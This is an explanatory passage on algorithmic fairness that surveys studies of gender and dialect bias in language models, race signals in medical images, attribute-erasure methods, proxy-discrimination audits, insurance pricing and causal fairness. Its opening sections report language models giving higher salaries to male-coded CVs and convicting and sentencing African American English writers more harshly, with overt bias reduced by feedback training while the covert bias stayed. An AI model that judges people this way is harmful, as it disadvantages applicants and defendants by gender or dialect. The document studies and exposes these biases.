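When a CV includes a name, the wording around it can matter as much as the name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five language models male and female versions of 2,484 CVs, keeping work history, education and skills the same in both versions. The male versions had names such as "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)" and descriptions such as "decisive", while the female versions had female names and words such as "empathetic". Every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by an average of between 1% and 2.8%.

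The researchers then tested the two kinds of cue separately on 300 CVs, using four of the models in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. The male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. Hiding the name would therefore have left much of the difference in place. Most of the models, including GPT-3.5, were old by 2026, so newer ones may respond differently.

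Redaction can hardly remove dialect cues without rewriting the text. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a sociolinguistics experiment in which listeners judge speakers of two dialects. They gave language models tweets in African American English and Standard American English, in some tests with the same meaning. One pair began "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They then compared the probabilities the model gave to words such as "intelligent" as descriptions of the writer. This method, which they call matched guise probing, uses no separate classifier. It measures how the model's own output changes with dialect, so it comes closer than an ordinary probe to testing whether the model uses dialect.

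The 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-4, associated African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in Standard American English.

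When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the same models gave much more favourable descriptions. Training on human feedback had improved these descriptions but had no clear effect on how the models responded to dialect. A company that tested its model only by naming racial groups could therefore have missed the problem.

Newer research suggests that the problem did not end with these older models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and C., 2026) found stronger bias when a model judged both versions of a tweet together than when it judged each one separately. Extra training reduced the bias for some traits in separate judgements, but did not consistently reduce it in comparisons. These findings matter for any tool that ranks applicants against each other. One likely cause of the bias is a lack of training data in African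 American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites an estimate that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets.

### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to identify a patient's race from medical images, which radiologists generally believe they cannot do from X-rays. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, including those from hospitals outside the training data. They reached 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

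The researchers tried to find out what the networks were detecting. Physical differences between the groups explained little of the networks' performance. The AUC for predicting race was 0.55 from body-mass index alone, at most 0.61 from the patients' diagnoses, and 0.65 from age, sex, disease and body size combined.

They then altered the images:

- Removing the brightest areas, which show bone, made almost no difference.
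- Networks could use either the coarse shapes or the fine texture, even when the filtered image looked like nothing recognisable to a person.
- In most cases, one-ninth of the image was almost as good as the whole.
- The AUC stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels, and a network still did better than chance with images of 4 by 4.

Cropping or blurring an X-ray is therefore unlikely to hide race unless it also ruins the image for diagnosis. These experiments found the signal nearly everywhere, but they don't show what causes it and can't rule out causes that nobody measured.

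The result does not hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested networks on heart ultrasound videos. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, even at a new hospital, but their race predictions were less accurate and did not transfer. They seemed to predict race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

Networks that can recognise race often make worse diagnoses for some groups, but not always. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared many models on six chest X-ray datasets and on images of skin and eyes. Models that encoded less demographic information often had smaller gaps between groups when tested on data from new places. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared one large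 model with radiologists. The model encoded race much more strongly and had larger gaps between groups, and it missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients.

Neither comparison proves that encoding race causes the gaps, since a model differs from a radiologist in many other ways. *Drop the shortcuts* comes closer to an experiment. It found that randomly altering the training images, a common technique called augmentation, made race harder to detect and the models fairer. But the augmentation may have improved fairness for another reason, such as making the models less sensitive to image quality.

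### Erasing the attribute

If a probe can find race in a representation, an obvious response is to remove whatever the probe found. The simplest method treats the probe's weights as a direction, u, and subtracts the part of the representation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and a person's representation is (5, 5). The part along u has length 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and subtracting 7u leaves (0.8, −0.6). After the same step is applied to everyone's representation, that probe gives every person the same score. But a new probe may find a different direction, so the INLP method trains another probe on what is left, removes its direction and repeats until linear probes do no better than guessing. LEACE, a later method, calculates in one step the smallest change that achieves this.

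Both methods can leave behind information that only a non-linear probe can use. Suppose one of the remaining numbers is 2 or −2 with equal probability for members of group G, and 0.5 or −0.5 for everyone else. A linear probe on this number has an AUC of 0.5, because members score higher than non-members half the time and lower the other half. A probe that squares the number first has an AUC of 1.

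Removing the wrong direction from word representations also does little to hide gender. When Parasurama and Sedoc used representations from which other researchers had removed a gender direction, the AUC for predicting gender from CVs fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. This is probably because a direction that separates "he" from "she" has little to do with the subtler differences between men's and women's CVs.

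Another approach, adversarial training, builds the erasure into the model. A second classifier, the adversary, tries to predict race from the representation while the main model learns to do its own task and make the adversary fail. The main model minimises

(error on its task) − λ × (adversary's error in predicting race)

A larger λ puts more weight on hiding race. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, applied this erasure method to a language model that summarises hospital records. They tested two representations that a hospital might store: the model's internal state at the last word of the input, and the average of its states over the whole input. After the erasure, they trained new probes on equal numbers of patients from five racial groups, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

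The erasure targeted the last-word representation and seemed to work, with a linear probe right 20.3% of the time and a non-linear one 20.6%. But there was little to remove, since probes on that representation in the original model were right only about 23% of the time. A linear probe on the average representation from the same erased model was still right about 32% of the time. When Liu and colleagues targeted the average directly, with a stronger adversary, the best result was still 31%.

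The success was also temporary. The researchers had chosen a version of the model from partway through training, and after 800 more steps the non-linear probe was right 22.8% of the time. Increasing λ did not help. At the highest value, the summaries were much worse and race was about as easy to recover as before.

Passing one test is weak evidence that a protected attribute has been removed, because an adversary or probe is only one of many possible classifiers. During training, the model can defeat its adversary by encoding the information in a form that this adversary cannot detect. Deleting words has the same problem. Parasurama and Sedoc removed the 40,000 features that their transformer relied on most, and its AUC for gender fell from 0.82 to 0.54, close to chance. But they did not retrain it on the edited CVs, and a new classifier might have found other clues.

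An auditor should therefore train new probes of several types after the erasure, on the exact representation that the organisation stores or uses for decisions, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. The auditor should also test the model's output separately. A classifier identified race correctly 29.9% of the time from hospital summaries written by Liu and colleagues' chosen model, and 29.8% of the time from summaries written by people, so even perfect erasure inside the model might not have hidden race from someone reading an accurate summary.

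## Testing whether a model uses a proxy

A test that tries to predict a protected attribute from the data would detect skin colour in photographs of faces whether or not a model trained on them used it. To find out whether a model uses such information, an auditor has to change something, such as an input or the training data, and see whether the model's output changes.

In the loan example, the lender refuses everyone in the North district, where 38% of applicants live, and approves everyone else. Suppose the auditor replaces each applicant's district with that of a randomly chosen applicant. The decision changes if exactly one of the two lives in North, which has probability 2 × 0.38 × 0.62 ≈ 0.47. This probability is the *influence* of district on the decision. If the lender had approved people on income alone, the influence would be 0.

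### Looking inside the model

A proxy may also be an intermediate result that the model calculates, rather than an input. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues therefore test every *sub-computation*, meaning any part of the model that produces such a result. In a decision tree, which reaches a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions, a sub-computation can be one question, a branch or the whole tree.

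One example is a bank that hides its use of race by lending to people in white areas, but also to people who have shown little interest in a loan and would probably turn it down. The lender in the earlier loan example could do something similar. Suppose half of the applicants from each group in each district are keen on a loan. The lender approves keen applicants outside North and reluctant ones in North. It then approves half of G and half of everyone else, so the adverse impact ratio is 1. But redrawing each applicant's district at random still changes 47% of decisions.

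The method calculates two numbers for each sub-computation. If X is its result and Z is the protected attribute, they are

association = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X,Z)

influence = probability that the output changes when X takes its value from a random person

H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, that remains once we know Z, and H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about X and Z together. Association ranges from 0, when X and Z are unrelated, to 1, when each perfectly predicts the other. The association between district and group G is 0.15.

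Association has to work in both directions because enough features taken together will predict almost any protected attribute. A measure based only on how well X predicts Z would flag nearly every model. It would also flag a bank that lends in a mix of white and Black zip codes chosen without regard to race, because the full zip code reveals race even though the bank's rule does not.

With these two numbers, the procedure is:

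1. List every sub-computation in the model.
2. Calculate its association and influence, using records that include the protected attribute.
3. Flag it if both numbers reach their thresholds.
4. Ask a person whether each flagged use is acceptable, since there may be a good business reason for it.
5. Repair the unacceptable ones by replacing part of the calculation with a constant, choosing the replacement that costs the least accuracy. Repeat until none is left.

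The auditor needs the model's code for this, and Datta and colleagues proved that a definition based only on inputs and outputs would lead to contradictions. The earlier example of two yes-or-no questions shows why. A program could check whether a person's answers match, which reveals their group, and then use that result and the second answer to work out the first. It outputs only the first answer, which reveals nothing about the group. The method flags this program but not one that simply returns the first answer, although the two always produce the same output. A developer could therefore evade the test by rewriting the code.

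### What the experiments found

The researchers trained a decision tree on the Adult census data without the sex column, treating a prediction of high income as an approved loan. The tree's first question, about the person's relationship to the head of the household, was strongly associated with sex and had a large influence on the decision. The repair kept this question but replaced a later one, about education, with a constant. This greatly reduced the influence of the relationship question and brought the whole tree's association with sex below the threshold.

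They also studied the promotion exams of 118 firefighters from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case. The complete promotion rule had an association with race of 0.044, but its branches for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. No minority candidate passed the lieutenant branch. The example shows how a whole model can look less connected to race than its parts, but with so few people, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

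The third dataset held credit decisions on 125 people in Japan. The researchers removed gender from the data and trained a tree. The tree's overall association with gender was only 0.005, but its first question, about joblessness, had an association of 0.020. A lender could probably justify asking about joblessness.

All these models were small. The number of sub-computations can grow exponentially with model size, and the researchers did not attempt neural networks, which would produce enormous programs. Their software also missed cases where many different expressions, each with a weak influence, add up to a strong proxy.

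### Searching a linear model

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, solved this last problem for models that add up weighted features:

Ŷ = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

They allow a proxy to contain any fraction of each term, so a candidate has the form

P = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

The association of a candidate proxy P is the squared correlation between P and the protected attribute. Its influence is Var(P)/Var(Ŷ), the variance of P divided by the variance of the model's output. The search is an optimisation problem over the α's, which maximises influence while keeping association above a chosen threshold. If even the resulting candidate has too little influence, the model contains no proxy by this definition.

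The exact problem is hard to solve reliably, so the researchers also use an easier version that replaces the variance of P with an upper limit. It runs in under a second and never misses a proxy, but it can raise false alarms. In one of their tests, its estimates of influence were usually three to four times too high.

An auditor can also exempt one feature whose use is justified. A proxy is acceptable if it stops being a proxy without that feature and is not much more strongly associated with the protected attribute than that feature. The second condition matters because another feature might be harmless alone but form a much stronger proxy when combined with the exempt feature.

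The researchers applied the method to the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago police used to estimate people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They did not have the model, so they trained a linear copy on data from 290,085 people. The copy explained about 80% of the variation in the scores. No proxy for race with an association of at least 0.05 (a correlation of about 0.22) could have an influence above 0.027. When they exempted gang membership, the association of every remaining proxy was below 0.033. This suggests that the original model made little use of racial proxies, but the copy could not reveal any that affected the other 20% of the variation.

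They found much stronger proxies in a model they built themselves to predict violent crime in 1,994 US communities. They measured race as the difference between the percentages of Black and white residents. One proxy combined 58 of the 90 features and had an association of 0.85 with race, compared with 0.73 for the best single feature. The model's predictions were also more strongly associated with race (0.65) than the actual crime rates were (0.48).

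### Where influence scores mislead

Another proxy in the crime model had an influence of 14.5. The influence of one part of a model can exceed 1 when correlated features cancel each other out. Suppose a score is 10A − 9B, where A and B each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95. The score has a variance of 10, but the first term alone has a variance of 100, so its influence is 100/10, or 10. The second term cancels most of the first term's variation, so most of that influence doesn't reach the output.

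Correlated features can also hide a proxy when influence is measured for each feature separately. Suppose the lender has ten columns that all reveal whether someone lives in North, such as postcode and nearest branch, and refuses people if most of the columns point to North. Redrawing any one column changes no decisions, so each has an influence of 0. Shapley values, a popular way of dividing credit for a prediction among features, would give each column a tenth of the credit. Only redrawing all ten together gives the correct influence, 0.47.

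Unrealistic combinations cause the opposite error. Suppose the lender has an anti-fraud rule that refuses anyone whose district does not match their nearest branch. In real applications the two always match, so the rule never affects anyone. But resampling the district creates a mismatch 47% of the time, which makes district look very influential.

An auditor could avoid such mismatches by drawing replacement values only from people whose other features are all the same. But if another column duplicates district, the replacement will always be the same district, and district's influence will be 0 even if the model relies on it completely. Redrawing related columns as a block works in both examples, although the auditor has to decide which columns are related.

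Influence also depends on how many people a rule affects. In the Adult data, 295 of 48,842 people were born in the Philippines. If a model rejected all of them and nobody else, this birthplace would have an influence of only 0.012, which is below most thresholds. The auditor should therefore check the local proxies from the earlier tests separately.

### Retraining without the feature

A simpler check is to remove the suspected feature, retrain the model and compare the results. If the decisions hardly change, the feature may have been unimportant, or other features may have taken its place. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) argues that models denied the most intuitive proxies typically use less intuitive ones instead.

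Fagan suggests judging a proxy by how much explanatory power it adds to the model. A proxy that adds none has no indirect discriminatory effect, but there is also no statistical reason to include it. This test is reasonable for a feature that is redundant by itself. But if two columns duplicate each other, each adds nothing once the other is present, even if the pair causes the whole disparity.

When the results do change, the auditor still doesn't know why the feature mattered. District might predict default because of something about the area, such as local unemployment, or only because it reveals who belongs to G.

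### Checking whether the coefficient shrinks

To separate these explanations, an auditor can put the protected attribute back in and see what happens to the feature's coefficient. Suppose the lender's records show these default rates:

| | North | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Group G | 20% | 15% |
| Others | 10% | 5% |

Living in North adds 5 percentage points in either group, and belonging to G adds 10 points in either district. The auditor fits two regressions:

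default = a + φ × North

default = a′ + φ′ × North + κ × G

Without group membership, the average default rate is 16.3% in North and 6.0% elsewhere, so φ is 10.35 points. With it, φ′ is 5 points. The difference equals the effect of G multiplied by the difference in G's share between the two areas:

φ − φ′ = κ × [P(G | North) − P(G | elsewhere)] = 10 × (0.632 − 0.097) = 5.35

About half of the district's apparent effect therefore comes from its association with G. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Treating it as proxy discrimination is a moral and legal choice as well as a statistical one. The US Federal Trade Commission used the same logic in 2007 to study credit-based insurance scores, and Colorado's insurance regulator proposed using it in 2023 to test life insurers' models.

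Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, found that the usual significance test for the shift is badly wrong. It treats the two estimates of the coefficient as independent and adds their variances. But both regressions use the same prices, so the estimates rise and fall together:

Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2 Cov(φ, φ′)

The usual test leaves out the last term. The researchers ran the test with and without it on car insurance quotes that ProPublica had collected from 34 insurers in 923 Illinois zip codes, all for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher. The feature under test was the state's figure for the average cost of claims in each zip code, and the protected attribute was whether at least half of the residents were non-white. Including the term made the standard error 92% smaller on average and raised the number of insurers with a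 statistically significant shift from zero to 34. For 16 of them, the coefficient also changed by more than 10%, the researchers' minimum for flagging an insurer.

The correction is important, but a flag is weaker evidence of proxy use than it appears, because the regressions predicted prices, not losses. Suppose our lender sets each interest rate equal to the average default rate in the applicant's district. District then explains the rates perfectly, and its coefficient stays at 10.35 after the auditor adds G. The check finds no shift, even though the same check on defaults attributes half of the effect to G. A regression on prices shows a shift only if it fails to capture the pricing rule fully. In Illinois, the shift could reflect pricing factors that the researchers could not observe, and the insurers may never have used the state's claims figures.

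Every version of the check requires the auditor to know each person's group, and Xin and colleagues found that using imputed race distorts the regression coefficients. Every version also tests features one at a time, so it can miss a proxy made up of several features whose coefficients each change very little.

Huang and Hooker also tested the price gap. An insurer passed only if the data gave positive evidence that the gap was small enough, and the test could return "insufficient information" instead of a pass or a fail. All 34 insurers failed. Annual premiums were $34 to $158 higher in mostly non-white zip codes than in white ones with comparable risk, exceeding the tolerance of $18.51. This is evidence of a disparity, but it does not identify a proxy. The risk figures were also several years older than the premiums and did not reflect each insurer's own claims.

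### Training with the attribute, then averaging it out

The same idea can produce a corrected model. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed training a model with the protected attribute, then removing its effect when making predictions. They found that this eliminates proxy effects and keeps more accuracy than banning every contentious variable.

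Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, developed essentially the same procedure for insurers. In the European Union, insurers may not charge men and women different prices because of their gender. Let μ(x, d) be the expected loss for a person with features x in group d. A blind model learns

blind price = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

where the sum runs over the groups. The weights P(d | x) are the problem, because they are guesses about a person's group based on the other features. The discrimination-free price uses the same weights for everyone:

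discrimination-free price = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d)

In the loan example, G makes up 30% of applicants. The estimated default rate for North becomes 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%, down from 16.3%, and the rate elsewhere rises from 6% to 8%. The remaining gap is 5 points, the same as φ′. District still affects the estimate, but only through what it predicts among people of the same group.

Lindholm and colleagues use invented health insurance data, in which 85% of smokers are women, to illustrate the problem. The last column is the average of the rates for women and men, weighted by their shares of the whole portfolio, 45% and 55%.

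| Claims per unit of cover | Women | Men | Blind | Discrimination-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

The blind model charges smokers much more than non-smokers, but 70% of the difference arises because most smokers are women, who make more claims in these data.

Auditors can also compare an existing price list with the averaged prices. *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) searches for the closest price list free of proxy discrimination. Its measure is the variance of the difference between the two lists divided by the variance of the actual prices. The measure runs from 0 to 1, can be broken down by feature, and does not require knowing how the insurer calculated its prices. If the lender charged its blind estimates, the measure would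 be (5.35/10.35)² = 0.27. The search may choose any fixed weights for the groups, and may add a constant or flatten the prices, which resolves doubt in the company's favor.

Averaging requires the protected attribute for training, which many companies lack or are not allowed to collect. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the method to privacy-protected attributes. The new prices may also add up to the wrong total. In the smoking example, they would cover about 110.8 claims when there were 112, so the insurer would have to raise them by about 1%.

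Averaging does not equalise prices between groups either. Women in the example would still pay about 4% more than men on average, because more of them smoke. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) describes a price that is free of proxy discrimination but fails the three most common tests of fairness between groups. The method may therefore satisfy people who object only to guessing gender, but it will not satisfy those who believe that women should not pay more on average.

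A newer approach, *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026), changes the probabilities used to calculate premiums until the premium is no longer sensitive to the protected attributes. In an example with two attributes, constraining only one left some sensitivity in the premium, so an insurer has to constrain both together.

Averaging also requires predictions for combinations of features and group that may be rare in the data. To average out sex in the Adult data, a model has to estimate the income of a female "Husband", and the dataset contains only one. Its estimate will depend mostly on how it extrapolates from other people. An insurer should therefore check how many people are in each combination before relying on the averaged price.

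## Causal graphs and what they add to proxy tests

When an auditor replaces an applicant's district with a randomly drawn one, the applicant's other features stay the same. If the applicant really moved, some of those features would change too, because a similar home outside North might be worth more. To account for these effects, the auditor needs a *causal graph*, a diagram whose arrows show which variables the auditor assumes cause which others.

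### Arrows, paths and interventions

An arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. A *directed path* follows several arrows in the same direction, as in group → district → home value. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out any direct effect.

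In the loan example, 80% of group G and 20% of the other applicants live in North. Suppose that G is a religious group. At least two graphs could produce these numbers:

- **Group → district.** Landlords outside North turn away members of G.
- **Group ← family origin → district.** Families from one country mostly belong to the religion, and they settle in North to be near relatives. Religion itself has no effect on where people live.

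The correlation is 0.57 and the Bayes factor is 4 under both graphs. The graphs differ in what would happen after an *intervention*, written do(P = p), which sets a variable P to a chosen value p and removes every arrow pointing into P. If everyone joined the religion, the share of applicants living in North would rise from 38% to 80% under the first graph, assuming North had room for them, but would stay at 38% under the second.

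Interventions can also reveal discrimination that comparing observed rates would miss. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that decides which teachers to fire and may be biased against those whose classes start the year with low scores. Half of the teachers work in rich areas, where 80% of classes start with high scores, and half work in poor areas, where 80% start with low scores. The table shows how often the system fires each kind of teacher.

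| | Poor area | Rich area |
|---|---|---|
| Strong class | 2% | 6.75% |
| Weak class | 1% | 25% |

Overall, the system fires 5.8% of teachers whether their classes are strong or weak, so it appears fair. But most teachers with weak classes work in poor areas, where the system rarely fires anyone. It would fire (1% + 25%)/2 = 13% of teachers if they all had weak classes, but only 4.4% if they all had strong ones.

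### Which paths to allow

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses causal graphs to separate acceptable influences of a protected attribute from unacceptable ones. Its first tool is the *resolving variable*, which the attribute affects in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. The usual example is graduate admission to Berkeley in 1973, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants. Women had applied more often to competitive departments, and within departments men and women were admitted at about the same rates. If department choice is a resolving variable, the path gender → department → admission is acceptable, and only a direct arrow from gender to admission would be a problem.

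A decision exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if a directed path from the protected attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the skeptic viewpoint, because every path is suspect until someone justifies it. Under their benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a variable that the auditor has labelled a proxy, such as name or home language. A model then exhibits *proxy discrimination* if intervening on the proxy P changes the distribution of its scores R, so that P(R | do(P = p)) differs from P(R | do(P = p′)) for some values p and p′. The choice between the viewpoints matters most for unlabelled variables, because only the benevolent viewpoint permits their influence.

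A proxy in this sense must be something that the protected attribute affects. Weerts and colleagues note that this is narrower than the statistical meaning. District would qualify under the first religion graph but not under the second, although it predicts membership equally well in both.

Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that no test based only on the observed data can reliably detect unresolved discrimination. In their proof, they causally interpret two scenarios from Hardt and colleagues. Both scenarios can produce the same attributes, features, labels and predictions, even though only one contains unresolved discrimination. The match depends on a precise balance between influences. This would be a strange coincidence in nature, but they argue that it is less strange in a predictor, because people design predictors to balance influences.

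### Why deleting a proxy can leave its effect in place

A small linear model shows how a proxy can affect a score that does not use it. Let P be 1 for applicants in North and 0 for everyone else, and let X be the value of an applicant's home in thousands of dollars. R is the lender's score:

X = βP + other causes

R = aP + bX

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

R = (a + bβ)P + b × (other causes)

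Intervening on district therefore changes the score by a + bβ, where a comes from the model's own use of district and bβ comes from district's effect on home values. If being in North lowers a home's value by $20,000 (β = −20), each extra $1,000 adds half a point to the score (b = 0.5), and the model also subtracts 5 points for living in North (a = −5), then setting district to North lowers the score by 15 points.

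| Model | a | Effect through home value | Total effect of North |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −5 | −10 | −15 |
| District deleted | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| District used as a correction | +10 | −10 | 0 |

If b stays the same, deleting district removes only a third of its effect. The effect disappears only when a = −bβ, which is +10 here. The score is then 0.5 × (X + 20P), so the model adds back the $20,000 that the district took off. The lender needs the district column to make this correction. Deleting the column is enough only if district does not affect any of the remaining features.

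An influence test that redraws only the district column would give the opposite result, showing no influence after the deletion and a 10-point effect in the corrected model.

The causal definition can also seem too broad. Weerts and colleagues describe a model for hiring software engineers that gives a lot of weight to years of programming experience and almost none to an applicant's major. Computer science students start programming earlier, so intervening on an applicant's major would change their experience and therefore their score. By Kilbertus and colleagues' definition, this model could discriminate by using major as a proxy for gender, even though it barely uses major directly.

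The correction also depends on the right value of β, which a simple comparison of districts may not give. Suppose that members of G inherit less, so their homes are worth $30,000 less than other people's in either district. G makes up 63.2% of applicants in North and 9.7% elsewhere, so the average gap in home values between the districts is

20 + 30 × (0.632 − 0.097) ≈ 36

If a lender took $36,000 as the effect of district, it would set a = 18, and living in North would then raise a person's score by 8 points. Comparing homes within each group would give the correct $20,000, but the lender would have to know who belonged to G and assume that nothing else affected both district and home value.

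Even with the right correction, members of G would score 15 points lower on average because of their smaller inheritances. A benevolent auditor who had labelled only district as a proxy would accept this. A skeptic who did not accept inheritance as a justification could either add 15 points for members of G or drop home value from the model. Adding points requires group membership as an input, which US fair lending law forbids. Dropping home value also discards differences in home value that have nothing to do with inheritance.

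### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask what would have happened to one particular person. A prediction Ŷ is *counterfactually fair* if its distribution would be the same had the person belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ with A set to a | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ | X = x, A = a)

A is the protected attribute and X is the person's other features. The person's background factors, U, are the same in both worlds, but anything that A affects may differ.

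One of their examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. To put numbers on it, let X be the strength of a driver's preference for red, let A be 1 for that group and 0 for others, and suppose X = A + U, where U is aggressiveness. The calculation for a driver in the group with X = 3 has three steps:

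1. Infer the background factor from the data: U = 3 − 1 = 2.
2. Change A from 1 to 0.
3. Recalculate the rest: X = 0 + 2 = 2.

An insurer that charges $100 per point of X would charge this driver $300, but would have charged $200 if the driver had belonged to the other group. Charging $100 per point of X − A gives $200 in both cases. In this linear model, an ordinary regression makes this subtraction only if it includes race, so fairness through unawareness introduces unfairness here.

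A model is certain to be counterfactually fair if it uses only features that the protected attribute does not affect, but there may be no useful ones. Kusner and colleagues had this problem with data on 21,790 US law students. They believed that race and sex affected the students' earlier grades, entrance exam scores and the first-year grades that the model had to predict. Their first solution was to estimate a hidden variable, "knowledge", that affected all three results but was unrelated to race and sex. Their second was to subtract the average effect of race and sex from earlier grades and exam scores, then use what was left.

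| Inputs | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| All features except race and sex | 0.894 |
| Grades and scores after the subtraction | 0.918 |
| Estimated "knowledge" | 0.929 |

The loss of accuracy is small, and it may not be a real loss, because accuracy is measured against grades that the researchers considered biased. The assumption that knowledge is independent of race is harder to accept, because Black students may have learned less if they went to worse schools. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual assumptions are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data, and say that models that rely on them should be provisional.

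Plečko and Bareinboim make two stronger criticisms. The first is that opposite effects can cancel out. In their example, women perform one unit better than men on average, pay rises by one unit for each unit of performance, and a subconsciously biased manager adds one unit to every man's pay. If a woman had been a man, she would have lost one unit of pay for lower performance and gained one from the manager's bias. The pay policy is therefore counterfactually fair despite that bias.

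Their second criticism is that the data and the graph together may not determine whether a policy is counterfactually fair. In the pay example, we could instead assume that the best-performing women would have been among the worst-performing men. The data would be the same, because nobody can observe the same person as both a woman and a man. But the policy would no longer be counterfactually fair, since those women would have earned less as men.

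### Splitting a disparity into parts

Plečko and Bareinboim prefer to explain the gap between groups. They sort the variables into four sets: the protected attribute; the outcome; *mediators*, such as education, which the attribute may affect; and *confounders*, such as age, which may be associated with the attribute although it does not cause them. The auditor then goes from the average outcome in group 0 to the average in group 1 in three steps:

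- The **direct effect** is the change if people in group 0 kept their own mediators but the outcome otherwise responded as if they belonged to group 1.
- The **indirect effect** is the further change if their mediators also became what they would have been in group 1.
- The **spurious effect** is what remains. It arises because the people in group 1 have different confounders.

With signs chosen so that the parts add up to the whole gap, the formulas are

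direct = Σ [P(y | 1, z, w) − P(y | 0, z, w)] × P(w | 0, z) × P(z | 0)

indirect = Σ P(y | 1, z, w) × [P(w | 1, z) − P(w | 0, z)] × P(z | 0)

spurious = Σ P(y | 1, z) × [P(z | 1) − P(z | 0)]

Here z stands for the confounders, w for the mediators and y for a favourable outcome, and each sum runs over all combinations of z and w. In an artificial version of the Berkeley case, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments. Science departments admit 80% of applicants and the others admit 10%, so the university admits 59% of men and 45% of women. Each department admits men and women at the same rate, so the whole 14-point gap is indirect.

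The formulas are correct only if no hidden variable affects both the mediators and the outcome, or both the attribute and either of them. An unexplained association between the attribute and the confounders is allowed. The data must also contain comparable people from both groups, which was the problem with female "Husbands" in the Adult data. The auditor does not have to draw the arrows among the mediators or among the confounders, because Plečko and Bareinboim proved that these arrows do not change the result.

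The direct effect is an average, so it can hide discrimination. In one example, a company favours men among younger applicants and women among older ones, both by 20 percentage points, and the average direct effect is zero. The auditor should therefore repeat the calculation within subgroups.

### A decomposition of deaths in intensive care

*An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to deaths among intensive care patients, using about 1.04 million admissions to 181 Australian hospitals and 38,844 admissions to a hospital in Boston. The mediators were chronic health, the reason for admission and the severity of illness. The table shows the majority group's death rate minus the minority group's, in percentage points.

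| | Australia: non-Indigenous minus Indigenous | Boston: white minus Black |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious (age, sex and, in Australia, socioeconomic status) | +1.8 | +1.1 |
| Indirect | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Total gap | −0.4 | +0.8 |

The total gap in death rates has opposite signs in the two countries, but each component of the gap has the same sign in both. Minority patients were younger, by 13.6 years in Australia and 6.3 in Boston, which lowered their death rate. They were also in worse health, and more of their admissions were unplanned, which raised it.

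The direct effect surprisingly suggests that minority patients were more likely to survive than otherwise similar patients. The researchers considered a biological explanation unlikely, partly because the two minority populations have very different ancestry. They suspected that the effect came from differences in who was admitted to intensive care. Indigenous Australians were 2.8 times as likely as other Australians to enter intensive care for a medical reason, but 14% less likely to enter after planned surgery. If people with poor access to a family doctor end up in intensive care with preventable conditions, the average Indigenous patient there may be less ill than the recorded measures suggest. A direct effect that seems to favour a group could therefore result from worse care earlier on.

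The labels in the first column are also disputable. Plečko and colleagues treated socioeconomic status as a confounder. But if discrimination has lowered the incomes of Indigenous Australians, socioeconomic status is a mediator, and its contribution belongs in the indirect part.

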